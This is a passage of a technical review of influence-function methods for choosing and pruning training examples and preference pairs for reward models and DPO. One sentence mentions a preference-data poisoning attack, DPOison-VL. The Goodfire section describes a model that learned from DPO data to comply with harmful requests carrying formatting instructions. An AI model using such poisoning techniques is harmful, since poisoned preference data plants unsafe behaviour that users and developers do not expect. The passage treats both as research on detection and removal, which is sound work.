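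Xu and Kazantsev are unusual in including the reference labels in their label count. The reference set for their misleading artificial dataset had 53 labels, and even with those included, scoring with a uniform average over labels needed far fewer labels than uncertainty sampling. Another drawback of a reference set is that the selection can overfit to it. This happened in their experiment on film-review sentences when they scored candidates with the true labels. Test accuracy began to fall after about 600 labels, while the loss on the reference set kept improving.

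### How much curvature contributes

Without the Hessian, ISAL becomes gradient similarity, which ranks candidates by the dot product of their pseudo-label gradients with the reference gradient. In the table above, gradient similarity achieves about three quarters of ISAL's advantage over random choice at 9,000 labels and scores almost the same as coreset (88.60% against 88.61%).

Including the Hessian probably helped a little. The version with it is better in all four comparisons, by 0.18 to 0.70 points, but only the larger differences exceed the 0.3 points by which the averages differed on identical data.

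The experiment may also understate how much curvature could help. To approximate $H^{-1}q$ for all of ResNet-18's parameters, Liu and colleagues used LiSSA with 250 images and averaged four runs. This is far fewer steps than Koh and Liang used, and stopping early underestimates influence in flat directions, where curvature should change the ranking most. Nobody has repeated this labelling experiment with a better approximation.

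The ablations remove either the Hessian or the test labels, but never both. A gradient-similarity score computed only from the labelled images would show how much of the gain remains without either.

### Uncertainty and class balance

Some of ISAL's gains probably come from picking images the model is unsure about. Confident predictions give pseudo-label scores close to zero, so the top-ranked images are mostly uncertain ones, whatever the reference set contains. The image experiments don't test this by comparing ISAL with a simple uncertainty rule, such as picking the images with the highest entropy. The closest competing method was learning loss, which trains an extra module to predict each image's loss and picks the images with the highest predicted loss. On CIFAR-10, it led ISAL by 1.4 points at 3,000 labels and trailed it by 1.1 at 5,000.

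Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that uncertainty matters more than the direction of influence. Their gradient-length score ignores direction and needs no reference set. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the entropy version reached 91.77% accuracy with 12,500 labels, averaged over three runs. SRAAL, which estimates uncertainty with adversarially trained networks, needed 15,000 labels for a similar accuracy, and VAAL, a related method, needed 17,500. The gradient-length score also outperformed the competing methods on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, although those averages come from only two runs.

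Wang and colleagues take their method's advantage as support for the influence bound behind it, but their figures allow another explanation. In the last round, 2,443 of the 2,500 images selected by the entropy version were among the 2,500 with the largest true gradients. So were 2,196 of the images selected by SRAAL, which never computes a gradient for selection. Gradient length and uncertainty evidently pick out many of the same images by that stage. The paper also treats a smaller gap between training and test accuracy as a sign of better generalization, but a training set full of difficult images narrows the gap by lowering training accuracy, even if test accuracy doesn't improve.

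Both this paper and the ISAL paper report that training on a well-chosen part of CIFAR-10 can give higher accuracy than training on all of it. The entropy version reached 94.39% with at most 20,000 labels, compared with 93.16% for the full training set. ISAL reached 94.28% with 25,000 labels, then fell to 93.55% at 50,000. Both groups suggest that some training images are harmful. But Coreset's accuracy rose and fell in almost the same way, peaking at 94.21%, so avoiding those images didn't require influence scores.

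**Class balance** is another possible source of the gains. ISAL's first batch on CIFAR-10 contained a disproportionate number of cats, birds and deer, the three classes on which the initial model was least accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing evenly from all classes would produce redundant data and that ISAL's bias makes learning more efficient. But ISAL was 3.5 points behind random choice after this batch, so the uneven mix didn't help in the round they use as their example, though it may have helped in later ones.

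A simulation could separate the effect of the class mix from the effect of the individual images. Since the researchers have all the hidden labels, they could take as many images from each class as ISAL did, but choose them at random within the class. If this control did as well as ISAL, the gain would come from labelling more examples of the difficult classes, which a project could do with a much simpler rule. None of these papers reports such a control.

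Similarly, part of GOIMDA's lead may come from having an ensemble of ten networks. A committee of the same networks could select candidates without influence functions, by finding those its members disagree on, but Yao and colleagues don't compare GOIMDA with one. Their simulation with known parameters shows that a good estimate of prediction bias helps, but it doesn't measure the contribution of goal alignment.

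### When reaching the goal doesn't help

A selection method can fail because its scores don't achieve the chosen goal, or because achieving that goal doesn't improve accuracy. Xu and Kazantsev distinguish these failures by plotting, for each method, both the usual learning curve and a curve of the goal itself, such as the reference loss, as labels arrive.

The two real datasets had pools of 9,586 film-review sentences and 14,948 images of letters. Both experiments used logistic regression and batches of ten, starting from 10 labelled sentences and 52 labelled letters.

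When the goal was a low reference loss, the two curves mostly rose together, so the goal was reasonable. Scoring with the true labels did well, apart from the overfitting described above, but the rules for filling in a missing label had no consistent advantage over the simple baselines. Influence estimates are most accurate in this setting, so the missing label is the most likely reason that selection didn't help.

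When the goal was low entropy or low Fisher information, selection with the true labels made the most progress towards the goal but gave the lowest test accuracy, so a benchmark that reported only progress would have ranked the least accurate method first.

These results make it harder to generalize from ISAL's success. Its pseudo-labels worked on CIFAR-10 once the network was reasonably accurate. But in Xiao and Liu's comparison, which used logistic regression, pseudo-label scores beat random choice on only four of nine datasets. Deep image networks may suit the method better, or ISAL's test-set advantage may matter more than its ablation suggests.

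### Using influence to choose between strategies

Computing influence only for examples that already have labels avoids the missing-label problem. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (Gupta and Lopez, 2026) uses these influence scores to decide how to divide the labelling budget between selection strategies. Its method, FractAL, splits each batch between several strategies, such as coreset and random choice. After annotators label the batch and the model has trained on it, FractAL computes the average influence score of each strategy's examples on a labelled validation set, which acts as the reference set. The next batch contains more examples from the strategies whose labels appear to have helped.

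The reward $r_k$ for strategy $k$ is minus its average influence score, smoothed over rounds. FractAL updates the strategy's share of the batch, $w_k$, by the rule

$$w_k^{\text{new}}\;\propto\;w_k\,\exp\!\left(\frac{3\,r_k}{\max_j|r_j|}\right),$$

and then adjusts the shares slightly so that no strategy drops out completely. Suppose three strategies have equal shares of a 500-image batch and their rewards are in the ratio 1 to 0 to −1. In the next round they get about 474, 24 and 2 images. The rule reacts quickly because FractAL is for experiments with only a few rounds, such as genetic screens that take weeks each.

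FractAL restricts the Hessian to the network's last layer and adds damping. Even with these approximations, its ranking of strategies on CIFAR-10 correlated at 0.7 to 0.8 with a ranking obtained by retraining. Replacing the influence rewards with retraining rewards gave similar final performance in all seven of the paper's experiments. Influence functions seem good enough for comparing the average effects of groups already in the training set, which is easier than ranking individual unlabelled candidates.

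When Gupta and Lopez gave FractAL three strategies to choose from on CIFAR-10, it reached 70.2%, compared with 69.4% for random choice, 67.8% for an equal split, and 71.2% for the best of the three strategies alone. With eight strategies, it reached 69.8%. These gains are small, but the averages come from ten random seeds on each of five data splits, many more runs than in the other studies. Across the seven experiments, which also include regression and gene-perturbation data, FractAL was the only method for choosing between strategies that never did worse than random choice.

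The validation set contained 1,024 labelled images, about a fifth the size of the final training set. In ISAL's experiments, accuracy with random selection rose by more than five points when the number of training labels increased from 5,000 to 7,000. Training on the validation images might therefore have improved accuracy more than using them to choose between strategies. The methods compared with FractAL used the same validation set, though, and many projects need one anyway to decide when to stop training.

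### How the benchmark affects the result

The experiments with FractAL also cast doubt on ISAL's comparison with coreset. In the ISAL paper, coreset reached 79.9% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels, about two points above random choice. In Gupta and Lopez's experiments with about the same number of labels and the same type of network, coreset reached 58.7%, more than ten points below random choice and the worst result of any strategy, but it was among the strongest strategies on their three regression datasets. A 12% saving over coreset therefore means little unless we know how well coreset worked in that experiment.

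The training procedure can matter more than the selection method. With about 5,000 randomly chosen labels from CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached about 78% accuracy in the ISAL paper and 69.4% in the FractAL paper. This difference is larger than any selection method's gain over random choice on CIFAR-10 in either paper. Someone with 5,000 labels might do better to improve the training procedure first.

Competing methods can also do worse for reasons unrelated to which examples they select. In ISAL's larger-budget run, the network trained with the learning-loss module reached 60.7% on the initial random images, while the other methods' networks reached 77.5%. When every method had all 50,000 labels, the learning-loss network was still more than eight points behind. Its low curve in that run therefore mostly reflects poor training. The comparison between GOIMDA and BALD has a milder version of this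 problem. BALD needs a network with dropout, which randomly switches off units, while GOIMDA and random choice used networks without it. Running random choice with BALD's network would have shown how much of the difference came from dropout.

Benchmarks can also obscure how much work a label takes. In object detection, annotators draw a box around every object, and images in COCO, a standard dataset for the task, have between 0 and 63 boxes. When Liu and colleagues counted boxes instead of images, every rival method in their COCO experiment did worse than random choice. They attribute the rivals' previously reported gains mainly to choosing images with more boxes. ISAL needed 16% fewer boxes than random choice to reach the target accuracy. Text has the same problem, since a long document takes longer to label than a short one but both count as one label.

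A simulation returns the dataset's stored label every time, but people label close calls inconsistently. With human labellers, a method that favours uncertain candidates may therefore fall further below its simulated learning curve than random choice does.

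## Influence scores on preference pairs that already have labels

Most studies that apply influence functions to preference data use pairs that already have labels. The label determines which of a pair's two possible gradients applies, so the influence score has a definite sign. Researchers use that sign to find labels that are probably wrong or to prune pairs before training. *DPOison-VL* (2026) ranks poisoned pairs by their DPO gradients, and the attacker knows the labels because the attacker writes them. Someone deciding which pairs to label doesn't know the sign, so methods that work for pruning may not work for this choice.

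### Detecting wrong labels

Min and colleagues planted errors in a real dataset and tested whether influence scores could find them. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies, and reversed 6.56% of the labels to mark the longer reply as preferred. In a second experiment, they reversed 4.17% in favour of the more flattering reply. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each corrupted dataset and used influence scores to rank the training pairs from most to least harmful. They computed the scores against reference sets in which the preferred replies were short in the first experiment and free of flattery in the second.

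The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered one. Ranking the pairs at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the reference pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
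| Distance to the nearest reference pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same rate of false alarms, though both models are now old.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, a reviewer has many pairs to check. Catching 80% of the reversed labels in the length experiment also flags 34% of the unaltered ones. The reviewer would have to read about 5,500 pairs to find 790 reversed labels, which is one in seven, compared with one in fifteen when checking at random.

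A very simple rule could also find the reversed labels in the length experiment. Every reversed label favours the longer reply, so flagging all pairs in which the longer reply won would catch every one. Based on the published shares of short and long preferred replies, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70. That is below the influence score but above every other method in the table, so part of the influence score's success may come from recognizing length. When Min and colleagues used a reference set in which the longer reply always won, the influence score's AUC fell to 0.202, which means its ranking was nearly inverted. The source of the reference pairs also mattered. Fifty pairs from Anthropic-HH were enough for good results, but 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of only 0.620.

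A check of the original labels is more convincing. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs without seeing the recorded labels. With the reference set of short replies, they disagreed with 47 of the 100 top-ranked labels and 13 of the random ones. With the set free of flattery, they disagreed with 55 of the top-ranked labels and 33 of the random ones. But they agreed with 38 of the top-ranked labels in the first case and 36 in the second, so a harmful score is a good reason to get a second opinion on a label but not to reverse it automatically.

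Min and colleagues tried reversing labels automatically and retraining. In the length experiment, reversing the most harmful 9.84% of labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs in which the shorter reply won, and lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the rest. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two groups, rose from 47.1% to 49.3%, compared with 49.0% when training on the original, uncorrupted labels. All three overall figures are no better than guessing, so reversing the labels taught the reward model to favour shorter replies without making it better at predicting preferences.

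The results were better in the flattery experiment, where combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. But the validation set had only 321 pairs, and more than half of them were also used as the reference set.

**Comparing annotators.** Influence scores might also show annotators where their judgement differs from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two simulated annotators, Alice and Bob, each prefer the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings, but they use different weights. Alice, the expert, labels 432 pairs as a reference set, and Bob labels 8,218 for training. The method splits Bob's pairs at the median influence score into a helpful half and a harmful half, fits a linear classifier to tell the halves apart by their ratings,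 and replaces Bob's weights with the classifier's.

Bob and Alice initially agreed on 73% of the training labels. The new weights raised agreement by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%. But Bob is a formula whose weights can be changed at once, and he and Alice give every response the same ratings and differ only in how they weight them. The simulation doesn't show whether a person could make the same adjustment after seeing a list of their most harmful labels.

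### Removing pairs and retraining

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested pruning on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B and scored the pairs with conjugate gradients and 100 reference pairs. After they removed the most harmful 10% and retrained, test accuracy was 1.5% higher than with all the data. They acknowledge that this gain isn't statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is about three percentage points. They also report no repeated training runs, so there is no evidence that the gain exceeds the variation between runs.

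The posts that the summaries describe had been deleted to save computation. Without them, the reward model couldn't check whether a summary was accurate, so labels that rewarded accuracy may have looked like noise.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared influence with gradient similarity. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the influence method's top 30% reduced it to 56%. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked no better than removing pairs at random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that helpful pairs lie in flat directions, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity, which would make the two methods nearly equivalent. But curvature is small in flat directions, so its inverse is large. Nearly equivalent methods should also rank the helpful pairs similarly, and these two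 agreed hardly more often than chance. They agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, so the difference in accuracy after removing those pairs was probably noise.

A larger experiment gave a clearer result. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that had learned a bad habit from DPO on 378,000 pairs. It complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although it had refused them before DPO. The researchers ranked the pairs in three ways, removed the top-ranked ones and repeated the training:

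- The gradient-based method was LESS, adapted to DPO.
- GPT-5-mini judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.
- A probe compared the difference between the two responses' hidden states with the change in hidden states that accompanied the bad habit.

When the researchers removed few pairs, LESS and GPT-5-mini did better than the probe. At 30,000 pairs, the probe did best and reduced harmful responses by 63%. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini. Swapping the labels on the probe's 30,000 pairs instead of removing them reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Removing data from the four worst of the 20 models that had generated the responses cut harmful responses by 84%, more than any ranking of individual pairs did.

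*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests on OLMo in which no attribution method, including EK-FAC, beat removing training data at random for most behaviours. The behaviours it names came from instruction tuning, so the result may not apply to preference pairs.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (*More RLHF, More Trust?*, 2025) propose pruning preference pairs but don't test this by retraining. They found that training on Anthropic-HH made models more likely to agree with stereotypes and less truthful, and used DataInf to find the pairs responsible. In their reference pairs, the model's response after training counts as preferred to its response before. The scores therefore measure how strongly each training pair pushed the model in the direction it moved. They treat mostly positive average contributions as support for the method, but one would expect the training data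 to push in that direction anyway.

### Pairs of medium influence

Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the best scores were not the best to train on for DPO, contrary to the usual assumption behind pruning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. After each of five passes through the data, they scored every pair against 3,000 reference pairs, using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. They split the pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and measured the loss on 300 test pairs.

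Training on the most harmful third of the pairs increased the test loss, as expected. Training on the most helpful third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, even though the average reward difference in favour of the preferred response kept growing. The model was becoming very confident about some pairs and worse on many others. Only training on the middle third reduced the loss steadily.

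Zhang and colleagues therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair if

$$\delta_1<\mathcal I(z)<\delta_2,$$

and discards it otherwise. The thresholds are percentiles of the scores, so the rule removes both the most harmful and the most helpful pairs.

They explain this by noise in the reference labels, which makes extreme scores unreliable. Noise is a reason to expect less from a pair with a very good score, but not to prefer a pair with a middling one. Suppose each score is the sum of a true score and independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. A pair with a score of −4 then has an expected true score of −2, which is still better than the 0 expected for a pair that scores 0.

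Overshooting seems a better explanation. The most helpful pairs all push the parameters in roughly the direction that lowers the loss on the reference set. Each might help on its own, but training on a third of the dataset at once can move the parameters too far, as the fourth copy of $y=7$ did in the example of the mean. This would also explain why the test loss fell before it rose. If so, using smaller batches and recomputing the scores between them would help. Zhang and colleagues selected each third once and kept it fixed.

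The middle third also contains pairs that the model has already learned well. Their gradients are nearly zero, so further training on them does little harm. Keeping them adds no labeling cost if they already have labels, but paying to label new pairs like them would be wasteful.

### LossDiff and the implicit reward margin

Exact influence scores took about ten hours for the 5,000 pairs with Llama-3.2-1B, so Zhang and colleagues developed two scores that need no gradients.

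The first score, LossDiff, uses a second copy of the model that has received extra training on the reference set:

$$\mathrm{LossDiff}(z)=\ell(z,\theta)-\ell(z,\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

If learning from the reference set also lowers the loss on a training pair, the model probably learns similar things from both. For a single small training step, $\theta_{\text{ref}}=\theta-\eta q$, and LossDiff is approximately $-\eta\,\mathcal I(z)$, where $\mathcal I(z)$ is computed without the Hessian. Pairs with positive LossDiff are therefore helpful.

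The second score, the implicit reward margin (IRM), is the DPO reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. It needs no reference set. Early in training, pairs with larger margins tended to have more helpful influence scores, with a correlation of up to 0.67. By the fifth pass, the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B had fallen to 0.06. The DPO gradient contains the factor $1-p_w$, which approaches zero as the margin grows, so a pair with a very large margin has almost no influence.

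The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores. Scoring 5,000 pairs took five minutes, excluding the time to train the second copy. Zhang and colleagues then applied the rule to 48,908 training pairs, with another 12,227 as the reference set. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts on which the trained model beat its pre-DPO version, as judged by another language model.

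| Pairs used for DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 | 73.5 |
| Random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Largest gaps in GPT-4's ratings | 81.1 | 63.8 | 79.8 |
| Largest gaps in a reward model's scores | 83.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 | 85.2 |

The selections kept 64% of the pairs for the two larger models and 56% for Pythia. Exact truncated influence, which Zhang and colleagues computed only for Pythia, reached 86.2%, so the scores that take less compute seem to lose little. The average improvement of 13.58% in the paper's abstract is relative, not a difference in percentage points.

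LossDiff-IRM beat training on all the data with every model in the study, so the improvement is probably real. Its lead over the reward-model filter is less certain. Adding the reference pairs to the full training set lowered Llama's result from 78.4% to 73.2%, even though those pairs came from the same dataset and had a similar mix of rating gaps. That drop is probably due to variation between runs, and it is larger than LossDiff-IRM's lead over the filter for all three models in the table. For Qwen, RS-DPO, which builds new pairs from the model's own responses, scored higher than LossDiff-IRM, at 74.1%.

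These results support trimming the extremes, but they don't show that the middle third is best. For Llama, filtering on each score alone removed only 20% of the pairs, split between the two ends, so many pairs with fairly helpful scores stayed in.

The rule also depends little on the sign of the influence scores. If the thresholds are symmetric around zero, reversing every sign leaves the same pairs in the middle. This may be why Llama still scored 80.4% with 40% of the reference labels reversed, which is higher than its result with the full dataset.

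Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair which helps one model can harm another. This is plausible because the gradients, the predicted probabilities and the Hessian all depend on the model. The pairs they selected overlapped more between Pythia models than between model families, and choosing pairs by GPT-4's ratings helped Llama but not Qwen. A more direct test would be to train one model on the pairs selected for another. If the conclusion is right, it weakens the case for putting much effort into tailoring the selection to the current model, because developers often reuse preference labels for later models.

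### What remains when the label is hidden

The table shows what remains of each method when a pair could still receive either label.

| Score for a labelled pair | What remains without the label |
|---|---|
| Influence score | The size of the possible effect, $p(1-p)a^2$ |
| Truncated influence | The chance that the label will put the pair in the middle range |
| LossDiff | The disagreement between the two copies of the model |
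| IRM | The size of the reward difference, but not its sign |
| Goodfire's probe | Relevance to the behaviour, but not the direction of the effect |

LossDiff survives best. Let $p$ be the current model's probability that the first response wins, and $p'$ the probability from the copy trained on the reference set. The two possible values of LossDiff are $\log(p'/p)$ and $\log\big((1-p')/(1-p)\big)$. Averaging them with the current model's probabilities gives zero to first order, as with expected influence. Averaging with the other copy's probabilities gives

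$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,p(1-p)\,a^2,$$

where the approximation again assumes one small training step and leaves out the Hessian. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The copy trained on the reference set thus acts as a surrogate labeller, and the result is squared influence without any gradients for the pool. For pair B, with $p=0.9$, suppose the other copy predicts 0.6. LossDiff would be −0.41 if the annotator chose the polite response and 1.39 if not, and the expected value is 0.31.

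IRM loses more without a label, because the size of the reward difference is known but its sign is not. Keeping the pairs with small differences is uncertainty sampling.

In Goodfire's probe-based ranking of preference pairs, the top five mostly involve crude or sexual requests, with the compliant response accepted. The bottom five include similar requests, but with the refusal accepted. Without labels, the probe could still identify both groups as relevant to the behaviour, but it couldn't tell them apart.

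A score computed before labelling can't detect a wrong label, because the label doesn't exist yet, but a project can check each label as it arrives. Suppose 95% of people prefer the polite response in pairs like B, and annotators record the wrong choice 10% of the time. About 14% of the labels will favour the less polite response, and only about a third of those will reflect a real preference. Discarding all of these labels would remove many errors, but also the real exceptions, from which the model has most to learn. Asking a second annotator about that 14% would keep more of the exceptions.

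The finding about medium influence is a problem for squared influence, which favours pairs whose score will be large whichever label they receive. Truncation tends to discard those pairs, so a project could pay for labels chosen by one rule and then throw them away under the other.

But the finding doesn't justify labelling pairs of medium influence. Many of those pairs have little effect because the model already predicts their labels. The extremes of a labelled dataset also include many labelling errors, whereas squared influence selects pairs before anyone has labelled them. And if overshooting explains why the most helpful third did badly, it is less of a risk with new labels, because they will push the model in both directions. A sensible precaution is to buy labels in small batches, rescore the pool after each batch, and test whether skipping the few highest-scoring pairs improves the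 result.

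## Experiments that choose preference pairs for labelling

No published experiment appears to have used the full influence formula to choose which preference pairs people should label. Researchers have used it to choose unlabelled images and sentences, and to prune preference pairs that already have labels. Gupta and Lopez consider influence impractical for choosing unlabelled examples in regression, because the method must first construct a label for each one. Preference pairs avoid this problem because each has only two possible labels, and a single gradient difference, $d$, covers both.

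Researchers have tested methods closely related to influence-based selection. The squared influence of a pair is $p(1-p)(q^\top H^{-1}d)^2$, and each method uses only some of these terms. None uses $q$, the gradient of the loss on a labelled reference set. The table compares D-optimal selection, ActiveDPO, the trace criterion, Zhao and Jun's design, and SHARP. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHARP for DPO.

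| Method | Source of $d$ | Curvature | Uses $p$ | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal selection | Last-layer features | Fisher information | Yes | Less uncertainty about the last layer |
| ActiveDPO | Gradients of low-rank adapters | Pairs chosen so far | No | Less uncertainty about the adapters |
| Trace criterion | Hidden states | Pairs in the design | No | A better final policy |
| Zhao and Jun's design | Fixed features | Fisher information | Yes | The right winner for every pair in the pool |
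| SHARP | None, because $d$ cancels | None | Yes | A reliably large training step |

### Information about the reward model

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of selection rules, in a paper retitled *Active Reward Modeling* for a 2025 conference. They trained a small network to predict rewards from a language model's embeddings of prompts and responses. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000. A "golden" reward model labelled the pairs in place of annotators.

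The researchers measured how well the trained reward model ranked 500 fresh responses to each test prompt, and how highly the golden model scored the response it ranked first. D-optimal selection did best on both measures, and its results varied less than those of the other rules over five repetitions. It also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Frequent retraining is practical because training on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

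D-optimal selection, which combines $p$ with the features, did better than entropy sampling, which uses only $p$, and better than a rule based on the determinant of the feature differences, which ignores $p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ therefore seems worth including, but ActiveDPO and the trace criterion both leave it out.

An exact search for the batch with the largest determinant is impossible, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start with every pair in the pool and estimate how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted for slightly less. This ranks the pairs by

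$$p(1-p)\,d^\top F^{-1}d,$$

where $F$ is the total information in the pool. Fifty copies of one pair share the credit, so each can score at most 1/50. But the copies still have equal scores, so if one makes the batch, the others are likely to follow. A pair unlike anything else in the pool can score as high as 1, which could again favour outliers.

When the researchers also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts, every rule needed fewer labels. A golden reward model can compare an answer about cooking with one about tax law because it scores each one, but people may find such comparisons strange. DPO also can't use these pairs directly, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

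Other methods choose the pair whose label is expected to reveal most about the parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes one for comparing trajectories (sequences of states). The method tracks the reward model's uncertainty in a small subspace of its parameters. When the remaining uncertainty is small, the expected information is approximately $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\,d^\top C d$, where $C$ is the covariance of the parameters, so the method ranks pairs much as D-optimal design does. In their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate such local approximations are for deep reward models.

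### The language model's own gradients

Lin and colleagues' method, ActiveDPO, chooses pairs without a separate reward model. In each round, the language model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. The method picks the 50 pairs whose gradient differences are least like those of earlier choices. A reward model then labels these pairs, and DPO trains the language model on them.

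Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. They compared it with random choice and two other active methods: APO, which assumes that the reward is linear, and APL, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which selects prompts with varied responses and pairs with large predicted reward differences. Models trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally had the highest average reward over 100 test prompts. With Llama-2 on summaries, however, all the methods ended with about the same reward.

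An upper bound motivates the score that ActiveDPO gives each pair. The error in the pair's predicted reward difference is at most a constant times the score, plus a small remainder. This doesn't guarantee that the method works on a real language model. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks and assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the two results it relies on remains unproved for transformers. The bound also uses the gradients at their original lengths, whereas ActiveDPO rescales them to length 1. Rescaling improved the results on long answers and made little difference on summaries, where lengths vary less.

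ActiveDPO's curvature term is also weak when there are few labels. The method compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Using fewer made the results worse, and using more didn't improve them. After ten rounds it has chosen 500 pairs, so its matrix $V$ covers at most 500 of the 8,192 directions, and the score weights all the others equally.

One side experiment supports choosing pairs for a particular model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each copy with DPO on three different sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. This result is more direct evidence than the limited overlap that Zhang and colleagues found between the pairs selected for different models. But the sets were whole clusters of similar data, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient scores can be used to find the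 right individual pairs for each model.

### Aiming at the final policy

Han and colleagues' trace criterion comes closest to having a target, because its matrix $I_\pi$ gives the most weight to the parameters that affect the policy's output.

To make the criterion practical, they replace gradients with differences between the model's hidden states at the end of each response. They then look for the weights $w_i$ on the candidate pairs that minimize

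$$\operatorname{tr}\left[\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,d_id_i^\top\Big)^{-1}I_\pi\right],$$

and use the weights as sampling probabilities. Sampling leaves some variety in the batch, whereas taking the top-ranked pairs might not.

In simulations where the theory's assumptions hold, a design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on the true parameters. The most informative test had 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The trace criterion's gap to the best possible policy was 4 to 44% smaller than that of Dope, a method based on D-optimal design, and 58 to 61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO. The comparison with Dope is the best available evidence that a target helps, because Dope uses much the same information without one.

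The comparison may be unfair to ActiveDPO because the simulation follows the model from which Han and colleagues derived their criterion. ActiveDPO also had to choose all its pairs in one batch, but in a linear model its scores don't depend on the labels, so more rounds would have helped only by producing new responses.

The tests with language models use simpler baselines. In one, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 175 labelled pairs. The trace criterion gave higher rewards than the baseline for the same drift from the starting model, both when it chose among 1,000 prompts and when it chose two of eight responses to each prompt. The baseline took the first 175 prompts or the first two responses, which should be equivalent to random choice because the order was arbitrary. The result is well supported, with 30 and 80 repetitions, but only for a small model and an easy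 goal.

The other test used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The researchers chose 80,400 or 96,480 of them, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The trace criterion had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature. However, the baseline took the first pairs in the file. If the file groups pairs by task or by when people labelled them, those pairs are not a random sample, and a random sample might have done as well as the trace criterion. Each win rate is also based on 500 prompts, so its margin of error is about four percentage points.

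The starting model had already trained on the preferred response from every pair in the pool. Both selections started from this model, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a real project wouldn't have those labels yet. The experiment also labelled half the pool, whereas labels are usually much scarcer in active learning.

### Near-ties

SHARP is based on the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an investment's expected return with its risk. Belakaria and colleagues apply it to the length of a pair's gradient. They want pairs that will produce a large training step whichever response the annotator prefers. The two possible lengths are $(1-p)\lVert d\rVert$ and $p\lVert d\rVert$. If both labels are equally likely, the mean divided by the standard deviation is

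$$\frac{\tfrac12\lVert d\rVert}{\tfrac12|1-2p|\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{1}{|1-2p|}.$$

The gradient cancels, which Belakaria and colleagues see as an advantage because it makes the score quick to compute. But the score then contains no information about the size of the step, so two responses that differ only by a comma score very high.

A second version, W-SHARP, weights the labels by the model's own probabilities, and its score simplifies to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}/|1-2p|$. Both scores are highest at $p=0.5$ and fall steadily on either side, so both rank pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. SHARP gives 5 at $p=0.6$ and 1.25 at $p=0.9$, while W-SHARP gives 4.9 and 0.75. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly and suggest that prior knowledge about the labels may not help. A simpler explanation is that the two versions choose the same pairs from any given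 batch.

The experiment is encouraging as a test of uncertainty sampling. It used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dataset and a collection of Reddit comments. At each step the method scored six times as many pairs as it could label, and it labelled up to 28,672 pairs in total. GPT-4o judged each comparison twice, once with the responses in each order. The win rate against the datasets' preferred responses was up to 5% higher than with ordinary DPO on the same number of pairs.

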